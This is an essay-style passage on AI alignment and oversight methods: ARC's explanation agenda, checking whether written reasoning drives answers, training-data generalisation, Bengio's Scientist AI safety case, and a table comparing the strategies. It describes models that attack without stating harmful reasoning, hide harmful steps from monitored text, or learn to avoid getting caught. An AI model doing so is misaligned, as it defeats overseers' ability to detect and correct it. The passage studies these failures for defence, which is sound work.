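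In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC that year, describes two bets: that everything a network computes has a good explanation, and that finding such explanations is practical. He thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach is wrong, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of discovering this within 6 to 12 months.

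ARC has also become stricter about what counts as an explanation. In 2025 it was willing to leave some facts unexplained, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. In a reply to Matolcsi, Christiano explained that this concession was worrying because if a queen's value can be a brute fact, "the model tells the truth" could be one too. ARC now makes a bolder claim that is much easier to test. It expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about the data that come from outside.

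Better estimates still wouldn't solve the vault problem, because somebody has to specify which outputs are catastrophic. If the specification covers only pictures, both plans have the same 0.049 chance of a bad output, and estimating that chance more precisely wouldn't reveal the theft. Christiano still thinks that explanations will help people define what they want by its causes rather than its appearance, but ARC hasn't worked on this much recently.

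### Writing the inference out

When a model reasons in writing, it works through the steps each time it answers, which is the reverse of amortization. If asked what the vault camera will show under plan B, a model might write that the door is weak, that the plan covers the lens with a photograph, and that the camera will therefore probably show a diamond anyway. A reader can then see the tampering without decoding any activations.

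Reading the reasoning helps only if the answer depends on it. In replays of Mythos 5's incident, many of the runs in which the model attacked contained no explicit reasoning about harm, so a reader looking for such reasoning would have missed those attacks. An auditor can test whether the answer depends on the reasoning by editing the text. If the auditor deletes the photograph from the reasoning and adds that nobody touches the camera, the forecast under plan B should fall from 0.951 to 0.02. If it stays at 0.951, the model is getting the forecast from somewhere else, perhaps directly from the description of the plan.

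Developers can easily undo the benefit. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. The chance of each answer is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r).$$

Suppose developers collect the answers and train a network to produce them directly from the questions. The network can match the left-hand side without computing anything that corresponds to $r$. The reasoning disappears, as D and T did from the camera forecast. The model wrote very different things under plans A and B but arrived at 0.951 both times, so the new network can reproduce the answers without preserving the difference.

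Such training is attractive because a model that writes 2,000 tokens before answering needs about 2,000 more forward passes than one that answers at once. Developers can instead require the network to keep writing out its reasoning, but then each answer still needs the extra passes. If they also reward reasoning for looking harmless, the network may learn to leave the harmful steps out of the text and still act on them.

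### Shaping behaviour through training data

Developers can also try to train good behaviour into a network without finding out what is inside it. How well this works depends on how far the training generalises. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) compared several kinds of training data on older Claude models. Training on situations like those in a test improved the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas worked much better. A model trained this way almost stopped misbehaving in one set of fictional dilemmas where it had the chance to misbehave itself. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

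Training the model to give advice also changed how it acted. We would expect this if advice and action draw on some of the same internal variables, but not if the network uses a separate shortcut for each. Training directly on the test situations, by contrast, may only have added a new shortcut for situations of that kind. The evidence for shared variables is indirect, because nobody traced the improvement to a particular one.

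Other training methods have also generalised. Anthropic used AI agents as alignment researchers, and the agents' best method for reducing deception still worked in a separate audit with long conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Mythos 5 could be an example, since its answers about harm didn't carry over to its actions.

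More varied tests can reveal poor generalisation, but Christiano worries about a model that generalises well from the wrong lesson, such as "avoid getting caught". More penalties would teach such a model to be more careful, and it would do well on every test it recognised as a test. He estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

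### Building the separation in

Instead of looking for a world model in a finished network, developers could build one deliberately. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), under the name Scientist AI. The design has two components. A world model generates theories that explain the available observations in terms of causes and effects, and gives each a probability. An inference machine takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$, and estimates how probable the answer is. With $\tau$ standing for a theory, the correct value is

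$$P(Y\mid X,\text{data})=\sum_{\tau}P(Y\mid X,\tau)\,P(\tau\mid X,\text{data}).$$

There are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network learns to approximate the result, partly from synthetic examples that the world model generates. This inference machine is amortized, but unlike an ordinary language model, its answers should match an explicit model. In the vault example, the world model would contain the rule that the camera shows a diamond if D or T (tampering) holds. If the camera showed a diamond under plan B and the inference machine put the chance of a real diamond at 0.9, developers could work through the rule, get 0.021 and correct the machine.

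The proposal is also meant to avoid giving the system goals. Each question has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained inference machine could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. But no real network is perfectly trained, so the safety of the design depends on what kinds of error remain.

LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published a safety case in July 2026. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), a network called the Predictor estimates the probabilities. It can answer at once or use a second learned component, the Explainer, which proposes relevant statements in ordinary language. The Predictor then gives each statement a probability and averages over them to reach its answer. This resembles written reasoning, except that the design makes the answer depend on the statements.

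The training data separate what people claim from what is true. A guard's report is recorded as "the guard wrote that the diamond is there", so the Explainer must include "the diamond is there" as one possible cause of the report. An auditor who wants to know about the diamond asks about the statement "the diamond is there", because asking about the report would only reveal what a guard would write. In ARC's terms, the aim is a direct translator for statements about the world and a human simulator for statements about what people write.

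This works only if the words "the diamond is there" come to mean that the diamond is actually there. If every guard had only watched the camera, "the camera shows a diamond" would explain the reports just as well. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to favor facts as explanations because one fact can explain many reports from different sources, and they treat this as an assumption that experiments have to check. They also acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

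Their safety argument doesn't need the Predictor to be right about everything. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much the release would raise the odds of harm, and the system withholds the answer if the figure is too high. To get a harmful plan past this check, the Predictor would typically have to underestimate the danger on many questions in a coordinated way. Take all the Predictors with about the same training loss, weighted by how likely each was before training. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous ones at any level of loss, and $C$ the most that training can multiply that fraction by. Then

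$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C\,R.$$

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because coordinated errors are rare. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing pushes it directly towards dangerous errors. The bound would apply even if the errors came from a mesa-optimizer inside the network.

The size of $R$ depends on how the network computes its answers. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the Predictor wrongly judges 20 questions to be safe, with a one in ten chance of each mistake. If the mistakes are independent, $R$ is $10^{-20}$, and even a $C$ of one million leaves a risk of only $10^{-14}$. But if all 20 judgments depend on one internal estimate of whether somebody has tampered with the camera, an error in that estimate makes them all wrong. $R$ could then be close to one in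 ten, and the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

A good world model would ideally have this kind of sharing, but it makes wrong answers agree with each other as readily as right ones. Questions with known answers would expose many of these errors, which would also raise the training loss. The dangerous errors are those the data barely test, such as wrong answers about tampering that leaves no trace on any sensor.

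The argument also takes the ideal posterior as its standard, and that posterior can miss a hazard if the data contain too little about it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. Much of the engineering is also unfinished. For example, the safety case specifies what converting raw text into claims and facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the safety case's assumptions, and in late July 2026 it announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components.

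### Combining strategies that fail differently

| Strategy | What it needs | If that is missing | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeting a search | A search with a replaceable objective, and a clear concept to aim it at | The edit fails or gives the network a wrong goal | A Sokoban network plans, but has no clearly separate objective |
| Extracting the world model | Stored dependencies that people can separate and read | A new planner inherits the gaps and exploits the errors | Mixed; edits to single facts spread poorly |
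| Reporters and lie detectors | A decodable variable for the fact | They answer from a shortcut learned from the labels | They often recover planted knowledge but transfer poorly between kinds of lie |
| Anomaly detection | An explanation that separates normal causes from others | Missed tampering or constant false alarms | Statistical versions work well on some tasks and near chance on others |
| Reading written reasoning | Text that the answer depends on | The text looks harmless and the network acts on something else | Often informative, but many attacking runs don't mention harm |
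| Training data | Training that generalises to new situations | Good behaviour only in familiar contexts | Some broad transfer, but often narrow |
| Scientist AI | An approximation without coordinated errors about harm | The safety check approves dangerous answers | A mathematical argument, with its main assumptions still to test |

Developers can use several of these at once, and the second column helps them choose which to combine. Suppose there is an even chance that a network represents D, and that a probe catches 80% of tampering plans if it does and none if it doesn't. The probe then catches 40% on average. Adding a second probe with independent errors raises the total only to 48%, because both probes fail when D is missing. Reading the model's written reasoning might also catch only 40% of tampering plans, but if it does so whether or not the activations represent D, combining it with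 the first probe catches 64%, again assuming independent errors.

A developer who looked only at accuracy on networks known to represent D would choose the second probe, which catches twice as much on those networks. The better combination also depends on keeping the model's reasoning. If developers later train the model to answer directly, the total falls back to 40%, even if its answers stay the same.
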